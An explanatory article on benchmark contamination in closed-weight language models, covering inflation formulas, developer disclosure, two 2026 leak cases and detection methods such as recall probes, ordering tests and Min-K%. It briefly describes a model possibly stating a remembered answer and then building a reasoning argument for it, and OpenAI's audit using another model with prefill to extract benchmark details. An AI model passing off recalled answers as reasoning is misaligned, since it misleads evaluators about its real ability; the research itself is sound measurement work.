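# Studying benchmark contamination when a model's weights and training data are closed

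## What is benchmark contamination, and what is needed to measure it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known correct answers, used to test language models, which are computer programs that produce text. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and technology executives cite their companies' MMLU results to shareholders, according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close equivalents in a model's training data. A contaminated model's score may overstate its ability.

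Contamination is hard to measure, especially in commercial models. Many of these are closed-weight models, which outsiders can use only through a product or a programming interface. Outsiders cannot read the training data or retrain the model without the suspect questions to see what changes. Much of the evidence therefore comes from other models, which researchers can download and contaminate on purpose.

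### Why test questions must stay out of training

Machine learning has long relied on splitting data into a training set, which developers can use however they like, and a test set, which is used to rank the finished models. The test questions have to be new to the models, because a model can correctly answer a question it has already seen by reproducing a stored answer. According to statistical theory, test sets should therefore be kept private. Machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet instead, and the rankings remained surprisingly reliable for years. Then developers began to train language models on huge, lightly filtered copies of the web, where these test sets were available.

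*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares contamination to an exam in which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having the answer key beforehand. Their marks alone are not enough to tell them apart.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leaked material. An exact duplicate contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has different wording but teaches a model enough to solve the item. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, includes a task to flatten a nested list. In the published training data of the model Olmo 3, the researchers found a program that does the same job with different code, which a search for matching text would miss.

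Some researchers use the word contamination more broadly. Angulo and colleagues include cases where a model with web access finds the answers during the test. That is a problem for evaluation, but it is separate from whether the training data contained the benchmark.

### How test material gets into a model

A model's behavior depends on its weights (also called parameters), a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, they refine the model for use. One common method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example questions and answers. Another is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs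 and penalizes bad ones.

Test material can enter during pretraining or fine-tuning. A web crawl may pick up the benchmark's own files, or a blog post that works through its questions. Fine-tuning sets may contain questions much like the benchmark's. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists deliberate inclusion by developers who want to rank higher on a leaderboard. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, add that after release, companies can retrain a product on what its users type in, which includes benchmarks entered by researchers.

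A test published after a model's stated "knowledge cutoff" may still have been in its training data. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), an evaluation on physics olympiad problems, points out that the cutoff usually describes the pretraining data. Developers may post-train on newer material, so contamination is possible for any test released before the model.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of a passage's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole passage, and the logarithm of that is the passage's log-probability. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01, or a log-probability of about −4.6. Training on a passage tends to raise its log-probability, so an unusually high value can be a sign that the passage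 was in the training data, but it can also mean that the passage was easy to predict anyway.

### Exposure and its effect on the score

Finding test questions in the training data establishes exposure, but not how much the exposure changed the score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) treats exposure and its effect separately, because an item may appear in training without changing a model's answers, while a small benchmark-specific association may change them without leaving an obvious textual match.

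The share of a benchmark's items flagged as contaminated can be a poor guide to how much contamination raises scores. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared 13 benchmarks with the pretraining data of two families of models. They flagged up to about half of the items in two benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, as contaminated, but found no meaningful effect on any model's score. For Big Bench Hard, they estimated that contamination raised the score of the largest model they studied by 25 points.

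The quantity that matters for reading a score is the exposure effect: the difference between a model's score after exposure to test material and the score it would have had without it. For a benchmark as a whole, a simple formula expresses it as inflation:

**inflation = r × (p_seen − p_unseen)**

Here r is the share of the benchmark's items that are "seen", meaning they were in the training data, p_seen is the model's accuracy on those items, and p_unseen is the accuracy it would have had on the same items if it had not been trained on them.

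Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 300 of which were in the training data, so r = 0.3. The model gets 90% of the seen questions right, but without exposure it would have got 60% right, the same as on the other 700. It therefore gets 270 + 420 = 690 questions right and scores 69%. Without exposure it would have scored 60%, so the inflation is 9 points, or 0.3 × 30.

We can therefore infer little about inflation from r alone. If training on those 300 questions had not changed the answers, the inflation would be zero even though r would still be 0.3. A benchmark with only 10% of its items seen would also gain 9 points if exposure raised accuracy on those items from 10% to 100%.

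The share r also leaves out the dose, which is how often test material appears in training. Researchers measure dose in copies per item or as a share of the training data, and the same number of copies can be a very different share for different models. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With up to 10 copies, the models performed near the level of uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies, performance jumped. Because the larger models trained on more text, 100 copies work out to about 21% of the training tokens for the smallest model (34 million parameters) and about 2% for the largest (344 million). Adding fresh text while keeping the number of copies the same weakened the effect of contamination.

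### The number nobody observes

The term p_unseen is the hardest in the formula to measure because it is a counterfactual. The model did train on the seen items, so nobody can observe how it would have answered them if it had not.

The model's accuracy on items that were not in the training data can stand in for its score without contamination, but only if the seen questions are as hard as the rest. Singh and colleagues used this method for the estimates above, subtracting the score on the "clean" part of a benchmark from the score on the whole. In the worked example, the seen and unseen questions are equally hard, so the method gives the correct inflation of 69 − 60 = 9 points. If the seen questions were easier, and the model would have got 75% of them right without exposure, the true inflation would be 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points. The observed scores would be the same, so the estimate would still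 be 9.

There is reason to think this happens. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, predicts that easy items will be shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's data. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational, so their 25 points may partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

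The formula also assumes that training on some items leaves accuracy on the others unchanged, which is not always true. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Comparing the two halves would therefore have shown almost no exposure effect. The sound comparison is with a version of the model that did not train on the material at all.

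Contamination can inflate scores without changing how models rank, as when two models each gain 9 points. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) ranked 47 models on original benchmark questions and again on reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997 (1 would mean identical order), and no model moved more than three places. Rewording is an imperfect check because it missed models deliberately trained on paraphrased questions. Newly written questions did expose those models, and the correlation using those questions was still 0.972. However, the 47 models came from openly released families, so the result may not hold for closed ones.

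### What each kind of study requires

The most direct way to study contamination is to search the training data for test items. This can establish exposure and estimate r, but most developers of frontier models do not release their training data, even when they release the weights (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025, *Test of Time*). Even with the data, a search can miss most semantic duplicates. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filtering methods on semantic duplicates they had already confirmed, no single method caught more than 6.5% of them.

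Without the training data, researchers can test the model for signs that it has seen the benchmark, such as suspiciously high log-probabilities. These tests usually require log-probabilities or the weights, though some use only the model's answers. *TRACER* (2026), a study of models that write code, notes that it is often hard to distinguish contamination from generalization, the ordinary ability to solve new problems, with such methods.

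A negative result is particularly hard to read, because the test may simply have been too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the number of items an auditor has to check for an 80% chance of detection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

**items needed ≈ (2.486 / (r × e))²**

The term e is the difference between the average test results for seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. With e = 0.5 and 30% of items seen, about 275 items are enough. With 5% seen, about 9,900 are needed, nearly twice the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. These figures only indicate scale, since Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples. Estimating e also requires comparable sets of seen and unseen items, and outsiders seldom know which items a closed model has seen or not seen. Angulo and colleagues conclude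 that questioning a closed-weight model cannot verify the absence of overlap, and that the truthful entry in a contamination report is often "unknown".

Measuring the exposure effect requires training the model both with and without the test material, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The version trained without it shows how the model would have performed had it not seen that material. Doing this from the start of pretraining is expensive. Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for every combination of size and dose, and the cost limited them to models of at most 344 million parameters. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper, and Singh's *LeakScale* used it on a model of 31 billion parameters. However, fine-tuning is less like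 contamination during pretraining, and Singh and colleagues caution that it gives a less clear signal about test items scattered through a pretraining corpus.

What outsiders can find out therefore depends on their access to the model's weights and training data. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and train further. If its training data are also public, as with Olmo 3, it is an open-data model.

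| Level of access | Searching the training data | Testing for traces | Measuring the exposure effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | No | Limited to tests that use answers, or log-probabilities where the provider returns them | No, without the company's help |
| Open weights, private data | No | Yes, but with little means of checking the verdict | Yes, for material that researchers add; earlier exposure remains unknown |
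| Open weights, open data | Yes | Yes, and researchers can check the verdict against the data | Yes, for material that researchers add, after a search for earlier exposure |
| Training from scratch | Yes, since researchers choose the data | Yes, with seen and unseen items known in advance | Yes, from the start of pretraining, but so far mostly in small models |

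## What do developers of closed models keep private, and what do they disclose?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their strongest models only through apps and APIs, and they keep private nearly everything they know about test questions in the training data.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 criteria for what they publish. This latest edition of the index covers models that have since been replaced, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although several criteria had also become stricter. Companies were especially secretive about training data. Eight of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, met none of the five criteria on the data's properties: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, outside access to it, and instructions for rebuilding it. Without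 the size, an outsider who knows how many copies of a test set are in the training data cannot calculate what share of the data they make up.

No company in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, including IBM, whose total score of 95 was the highest in the index's history. A year earlier, *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models and found that nine developers had given enough information to put their test scores in context. Four had published their training data, and five had published an analysis of the overlap or described how they filtered it out. Four of those five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer) got no credit on this point in the 2025 index, which looked at newer models. However, the two studies used different thresholds, so some of the apparent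 decline may come from stricter scoring.

Some providers return log-probabilities for the tokens a model generates along with its answer. But testing whether a model has seen a benchmark question usually requires the log-probability of the question itself, which is in the researcher's prompt rather than the model's output, so the log-probabilities provided are often not the ones needed. Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A full trace might show a model stating a remembered answer and then constructing an argument for it, but developers often show customers only a summary.

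### Why developers hold back

Copyright is one reason developers keep training data private, since a detailed list of sources could help future plaintiffs. Wan and colleagues argue that lawsuits against model developers discourage openness about training data, and note that Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion in 2025.

Competition is another reason for secrecy. A model's quality depends partly on how its developer chose and prepared the training data. Rivals can also train their own models on a model's outputs, which is called distillation. IDC (2026), a market research firm, describes distillation as a leading competitive risk for AI suppliers, and notes that Elon Musk acknowledged under oath that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok. Reasoning traces are particularly useful for distillation. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September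 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full traces.

Developers also keep some information private for security reasons. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could use log-probabilities and related interface features to recover one layer of the weights of commercial models. Publishing the weights is riskier, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies or stop users from training away the safeguards.

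Critics reply that none of this forces companies to be as secretive as they are. IBM met all 34 of the index's criteria on data, computing power and other inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. Wan and colleagues conclude that the difference is largely a matter of choice. IBM is an imperfect comparison because it sells mainly to businesses, and business-focused companies scored much higher on these criteria than the rest.

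Zhang and colleagues make a narrower request. Instead of publishing its training data, a developer that reports a score on a public test could report how much the data overlaps with that test and how it measured the overlap, much as a statistician reports a confidence interval. This request is harder to refuse because a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from the number of GPQA questions in a training corpus, and an author suing over a book would have little use for it.

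Outsiders would still have to trust a developer's number. Zhang and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing a contamination analysis for GPT-4, but they also cite an outside check on CodeForces problems, in which GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems are a small sample, and the recent ones may have been harder, but the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance that its CodeForces score was free of contamination.

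Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that developers increasingly share information privately with people outside the company, and that both voluntary commitments and recent laws encourage this. Private sharing may help a regulator, but it does not help someone comparing two published benchmark scores.

### What a system card can tell the reader

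A system card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities, risks and testing. Some cards include a section on decontamination, which means filtering test material out of the training data. For example, in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic describes its decontamination methods and acknowledges that they did not fully work.

Anthropic lists three filters. It removed documents that contained several exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer test items, it removed documents that shared a large proportion of their word sequences with the test. It also searched for canary strings, which are unique codes that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find and exclude those files. Anthropic reports that some test material remained, particularly from AIME, a mathematics competition whose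 problems are widely discussed and reworded online.

This is more than many developers disclose, and it gives readers a reason to be careful with the AIME score. They can't tell how careful to be without knowing at least how many AIME problems remained in the training data and how often each one appeared, and that data is private.

When a developer describes its filters, outsiders can also try them on other data. Spiesberger and colleagues tried the Opus 4.5 filters, among others, on the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data. The Opus 4.5 filters removed 0.78% of the duplicates of CodeForces problems and 0.04% of the duplicates of MBPP problems. So a developer can truthfully say in a system card that it decontaminated its data even if a great deal of reworded test material remains. The experiment cannot show how much remains in Anthropic's own data.

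### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a template in July 2025. Companies must state the types of data they used, give a broad range for the amount of each, and describe their sources by category (public datasets, licensed data, material crawled from the web, user data and synthetic data). They must name the large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most content, normally the top 10% of the domains they crawled. They must also describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

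The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with legal rights over the data, and it would rarely reveal a leaked test set. Benchmarks are too small to count as large datasets. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has only 198 items. A list of domains reveals little more. If a company names GitHub, which hosts millions of software projects, the reader learns that the crawler visited a site where many benchmarks are available, but not whether it collected them or whether a filter later removed them. The template has no field for overlap with evaluations.

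### An audit of 41 documents

In August 2026 Angulo and colleagues tried to measure what evaluators say about contamination when they report a score. Two outside coders read 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 reports by third parties. In each one they looked at the first capability score in the main text and recorded whether the document fully reported, partly reported or left out eight kinds of information. Five of these concerned different routes by which a model might get hold of an answer:

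| Type | What reaches the model | Documents that fully report on it | Full or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any form | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative | The source material behind the item | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal | The later outcome that the item asks about | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional | The general pattern of the items | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test itself | 5% | 38% |

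The percentages cover the 38 documents that remained after exclusions, except for the last row, which covers the 21 where the model could look up answers. No document addressed all five types. The acquired type is not benchmark contamination in the sense used here.

These figures can understate how much a document discloses, because the coders ignored precautions that applied only to other benchmarks in the same document. A system card could discuss the decontamination of one test at length and still get a zero because its first score came from another. Angulo and colleagues chose this rule to capture typical reporting instead of the best example in each document. They also point out that a system card may cover dozens of evaluations, which leaves little room for details about any one of them.

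The coders also often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored between 0.00 and 0.35 on the eight variables. When one coder recoded some documents, the agreement with their own earlier work was 0.84. The two zeros overstate the disagreement, because the coders gave the same code 79% of the time. Nearly every document lacked information on those points, and the scale gives little credit for agreeing on something that is almost always absent. The disagreement over acquired answers was more serious because the coders often could not agree on whether the question applied. One of the paper's authors, who knew its hypotheses, then settled the disputed entries. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the general finding that such reporting is rare rests largely on absences that both coders found.

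Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany every published score. It has four fields:

- **Strata:** the scores on separate parts of the test population, such as rare and common diseases.
- **Elicitation:** the software around the model and how many attempts it had.
- **Contamination controls:** for each of the five types, whether the evaluator controlled it, did not control it, does not know, or considers it not applicable.
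- **Regeneration:** whether anyone can produce fresh test items by the same procedure.

An evaluator who enters "unknown" should also say why. The information may be impossible to verify, nobody may have checked, or the developer may know and be keeping it confidential. For closed models, this is the most useful part of the form. At present, a developer that searched its data and found half the test set can publish the same bare score as one that never looked. On the form, the two developers would have to give different answers, although the form cannot detect a lie. The audit also does not show that the form is easy to use, because the coders were interpreting other people's documents, not reporting on their own evaluations.

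### Two leaks in July 2026

Two cases from the same month show how much outsiders' ability to find contamination depends on whether they can read the training data. The first involves Soofi S, an open-data model from a German research consortium. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset the team built from rephrased practice questions for 25 benchmarks. The dataset was supposed to use only the parts of those benchmarks meant for training. Shortly after the release, people examining the published dataset found rephrased questions from GPQA's test set, including the Diamond questions, in English and in machine-translated German.

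This happened because the consortium's software selected data by the name "train". GPQA has no training portion, but the website that hosts it files the whole test set under that name by default. A wider check then found the same mistake with three other benchmarks (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks), none of which the team had used to evaluate the model.

Nothing in the training records had looked wrong. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose steadily from 32.3 to 43.4 during the late stage of pretraining that included the leaked questions. Over the same period, the model gained 18.3 points on the programming test HumanEval and 9 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. The 11-point rise on GPQA Diamond does not isolate the effect of the leaked questions, because the model was also learning from trillions of tokens of other material. The leak involved a benchmark result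 that the team had advertised. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the first version of the report put Soofi S 9.6 points ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, on GPQA Diamond.

The consortium removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for every model it had compared, and published a corrected dataset. It now checks each dataset against an approved list based on the benchmark's original publication, which deals with the cause directly. It also searches the final training mixture for word sequences that appear in its tests. This search would be a weak defense against the same accident, because the leaked questions had been reworded.

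In the second case, the information came from the developer. Cursor, which makes programming tools, trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor says that an earlier copy of its own codebase accidentally entered the training data. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, which Epoch AI describes as Cursor's internal test of coding agents, with tasks from real sessions in Cursor's software. Cursor says the exact impact is unclear. It left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, though a chart caption on the model's product page lists CursorBench. It has removed the codebase from the data for future models and is working on a larger update to the test.

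Cursor deserves some credit for disclosing this, since no one outside could have found the codebase by searching unpublished data. But outsiders have only its footnote, in which Cursor does not say which tasks were affected, how many copies of the code there were, or whether the code included the solutions. With Soofi S, anyone can look up the leaked questions. The team also plans to release intermediate versions of the model, so another group that can pay for the computing time could in principle continue training from one of them with the questions removed and estimate their effect.

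### Does openness get punished?

If people count known leaks, the developers who publish everything will look the most careless. The Soofi team, an open developer, had to withdraw a score and publish a correction after its labeling mistake. A closed developer that made the same mistake would have seen the same unremarkable rise in its GPQA score and would probably still be advertising the result. In a similar case, Spiesberger and colleagues found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, had been copied word for word into Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

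Many companies publish a model's weights but keep its training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that open-weight developers score higher on average than closed ones, but that three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, are in the bottom half. Fear of being caught with test questions in the data may not be the reason companies withhold it, because a developer worried about copyright would do the same.

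Participants in the Soofi project, however, argue that the discovery shows that openness works, since the community could find the mistake only because the data was public, The Decoder reports. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the facts support them. Outsiders did a check that the team had failed to do, and the team published its correction within two weeks of the release. The penalty was also fairly small. The consortium says that removing GPQA did not change the model's ranking.

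Even without access to a closed model's training data, testers can sometimes find strong evidence that the model has seen a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, for some tasks in this software-repair benchmark, every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. This method works best when a model has memorized something distinctive, and it may miss exposure to a few lightly reworded science questions.

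Rerunning a benchmark is not a reliable way to detect contamination, because a contaminated model will usually get the same inflated score whoever runs the test. It can, however, help check whether developers report their scores accurately. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with the results of its own tests and found that most of them matched closely, which is good evidence that developers were not making up their numbers.

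It is unknown how much the fear of exposure influences developers, and a couple of embarrassing cases are too few to tell. The unfairness would shrink if closed developers also had to report overlap, as Zhang and colleagues want. Readers can reduce it too, by treating a score with no contamination statement as unknown rather than clean. By that standard, Soofi S offers more than the leading commercial models do, because although one benchmark was withdrawn, anyone can check its other scores against the data.

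## What can be learned from a closed model's answers alone?

Outsiders who cannot read a closed model's training data can still give the model carefully chosen text and study what comes back. Researchers have devised many contamination tests on this principle, and most belong to one of four families:

| Test | What the tester supplies | What the tester needs back |
|---|---|---|
| Recall probe | Part of a test item, or only its name | Written answers |
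| Ordering test | The whole benchmark, in its published order and in shuffled orders | The log-probability of the supplied text |
| Familiarity score | Test items, alone or with others in front | Usually the log-probability of the supplied text |
| Score gap | The benchmark and a comparable set of questions | Whether each answer is right |

Strictly speaking, only recall probes and score gaps work with answers alone. The other two families, ordering tests and familiarity scores, usually need log-probabilities, which few closed models provide. They still matter here because the ordering test gives unusually strong evidence of exposure, and researchers have begun to develop familiarity scores that don't need log-probabilities.

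### Can the model recite the test?

A recall probe gives a model part of a test item and checks whether it can produce the rest. Anyone with chat access to the model can try this. OpenAI did it on a large scale in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each taken from a real issue in an open-source Python project. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The reference solution is the fix a human programmer wrote. The projects and the benchmark are public, so a web crawl can easily pick up both the problems and the fixes.

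OpenAI first became suspicious when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) included this parameter and a guess that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" (Django versions). OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had information from the release notes for the finished change. An outsider who saw only a summary of the reasoning would probably have missed this.

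OpenAI then had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, reference fix and tests. Over 15 turns, it tried to get the other model to produce details of the task, and it could change tactics after each reply. It could also write the opening words of the other model's answer, a technique called prefill. A judge model rated the evidence of contamination in each reply from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 could give the answer away by accident, another judge checked the strong cases for hints that revealed too much, and OpenAI reviewed its published examples by hand.

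All three models reproduced some reference fixes or task text. Given only the ID of a Django task about usernames, Gemini 3 Flash returned details of the task description word for word, along with the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Given a task ID and part of a sentence from that task's description, GPT-5.2 produced the two lines that the fix had added to Django's login code. OpenAI calls this the exact reference fix, which is a slight overstatement because, in the published transcript, GPT-5.2 puts the two lines before a step they should follow.

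The Claude example is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method involved in a task from the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment and four lines of code that the fix removed. Nobody could guess the comment word for word, but both were in Astropy's public code before the fix, so the model could have learned them without seeing the benchmark or the solution. Models taking the test are also given that code.

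OpenAI did not publish how many strong cases it found for each model, so we can't tell from the audit how much of the benchmark each one had seen. It did report evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it gave no figure for this either. Flawed tests are a plausible reason. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accept only a function with a particular name that the description never mentions. A correct solution that used another name would fail such a test, but a model that had seen the fix would know which name to use. However, well-known bugs may be both easier to recall and easier to solve, so a link between recall and success does not prove that one caused the other.

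OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix. It later withdrew the recommendation for a different reason. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken.

A failed recall probe is very weak evidence, because the model may decline to recite or may have learned enough to answer a question without being able to reproduce its wording. A successful probe can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 optimization tasks based on published papers, asked models to describe each paper's problem and method from its title alone. Claude Fable 5 showed signs of knowing 103 of the papers (57.2%). Of the other eleven models, eight did so for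 at most 17 papers each, and the highest count was 30. *FrontierOR* treats this as evidence of possible familiarity and cautions that it does not prove the model used what it remembered. When the results were recalculated on only the 74 tasks for which no model had raised suspicion, some middle-ranked models changed places, but the leaders in solution quality stayed the same.

For multiple-choice tests, researchers often hide one of the wrong options and have the model fill it in. Knowledge of the subject helps less here, because a question can have many wrong answers. It still helps somewhat, so the tester has to know how often a model succeeds on questions it has never seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on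 existing benchmarks. The researchers suspect, though, that a pattern in some of the options helped the models guess even on the new questions.

Without that kind of baseline, the results can look alarming. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports signs of memorization for 72.5% of 513 MMLU questions, averaged over six models. Much of this comes from an exercise in which the models filled in a single missing word. The paper compares their success with a random pick from the whole vocabulary, but the rest of a sentence often makes the missing word easy to guess. The models exactly reproduced a hidden wrong option much less often, at 14.2% on average.

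### Does the model prefer the published order?

Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that never trained on the benchmark file should assign that order no higher probability than any other, but a model that trained on it may have learned which question follows which and so assign the published order a higher probability. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) based a statistical test on this difference in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

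The tester joins the questions into one long text in their published order and obtains its log-probability from the model. The tester then shuffles the questions many times and obtains the log-probability of each shuffled version. In its simplest form, the statistic is:

**p = (1 + number of shuffled orders more probable than the published order) / (1 + number of shuffled orders)**

Suppose the tester makes 99 shuffles and the model gives two of them a higher probability than the published order. Then p = 3/100 = 0.03.

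The test's main advantage is a guaranteed limit on false positives. If the model never saw the benchmark, the published order is one of 100 arbitrary orders and has a 5% chance of being among the five most probable. A tester who declares contamination only when p is 0.05 or lower will therefore wrongly flag an unexposed model at most 5% of the time, whatever its other training data and however difficult the questions.

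The guarantee depends on the order of the questions being arbitrary. If a file numbers its questions or groups similar ones together, any competent model may assign a higher probability to the published order, even if it was not trained on the file. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files. As a check, they ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical literature, which could not have included the benchmarks.

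The simple version also needs a huge number of shuffles to produce very strong evidence, since 99 shuffles can never give a p below 0.01. To get around this, the researchers split the benchmark into blocks and calculate for each one:

**s = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders**

A t-test then checks whether the average of s across the blocks is above zero by more than chance would explain. This version limits false positives only approximately, but it can produce extremely small values of p with a reasonable amount of computation.

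To see how sensitive the method was, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The block version detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values far below one in a billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, it began to detect test sets at around four copies.

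They also tested several open-weight models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on the science benchmark ARC-Easy, which is only borderline evidence among dozens of tests. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, reported more positives. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B all had p-values below 0.001 on some benchmarks, but the base version of Gemma did not. Gemma's post-training data may have included the test sets, which would explain the difference.

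With a suitable benchmark, a clear positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on the questions in their published order. A negative result does not rule out many kinds of exposure. The file may have appeared only once, or the developer may have shuffled it before training. The training data may also have contained the questions as reworded copies or on separate web pages. A positive result does not show whether this exposure improved the model's answer to any question.

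Outsiders can run this test on few closed models, despite the words "black box" in the paper's title. Proof of this kind would be most useful for closed models.

### Is the wording suspiciously familiar?

Familiarity scores look for traces of training in the wording of the items themselves. A high log-probability is a poor guide on its own, since some text is easy to predict anyway. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, tried to get a clearer signal by using only the least predictable tokens in a passage. They reasoned that new text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, and that text from the training data contains fewer of them. Their score, Min-K%, is the average log-probability of those tokens:

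**Min-K%(x) = (1 / E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)**

The sum covers only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of tokens in that group. Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best. For a question of ten tokens, the score therefore uses the two least probable ones. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the score is about −4.3. If they are 0.1 and 0.2, it is about −2.0, which makes it more likely that the question was in the training data. The tester has to choose the score above which a question is treated as part of the training data.

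Researchers usually rate such methods by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 on Wikipedia articles from before and after the models' training, and an AUC of 0.86 on a LLaMA model that Shi and colleagues had deliberately trained on items from four benchmarks. But that training run had only 27 million tokens, and the result depended heavily on the settings. With a learning rate ten times lower, so that each training step changed the model less, the AUC for the reading test BoolQ fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

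Other researchers have found Min-K% less reliable. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), it tends to flag unseen text made up of common words. A successor, Min-K%++, adjusts the probabilities to improve the score, but it needs the probability of every token in the model's vocabulary, which closed models do not provide.

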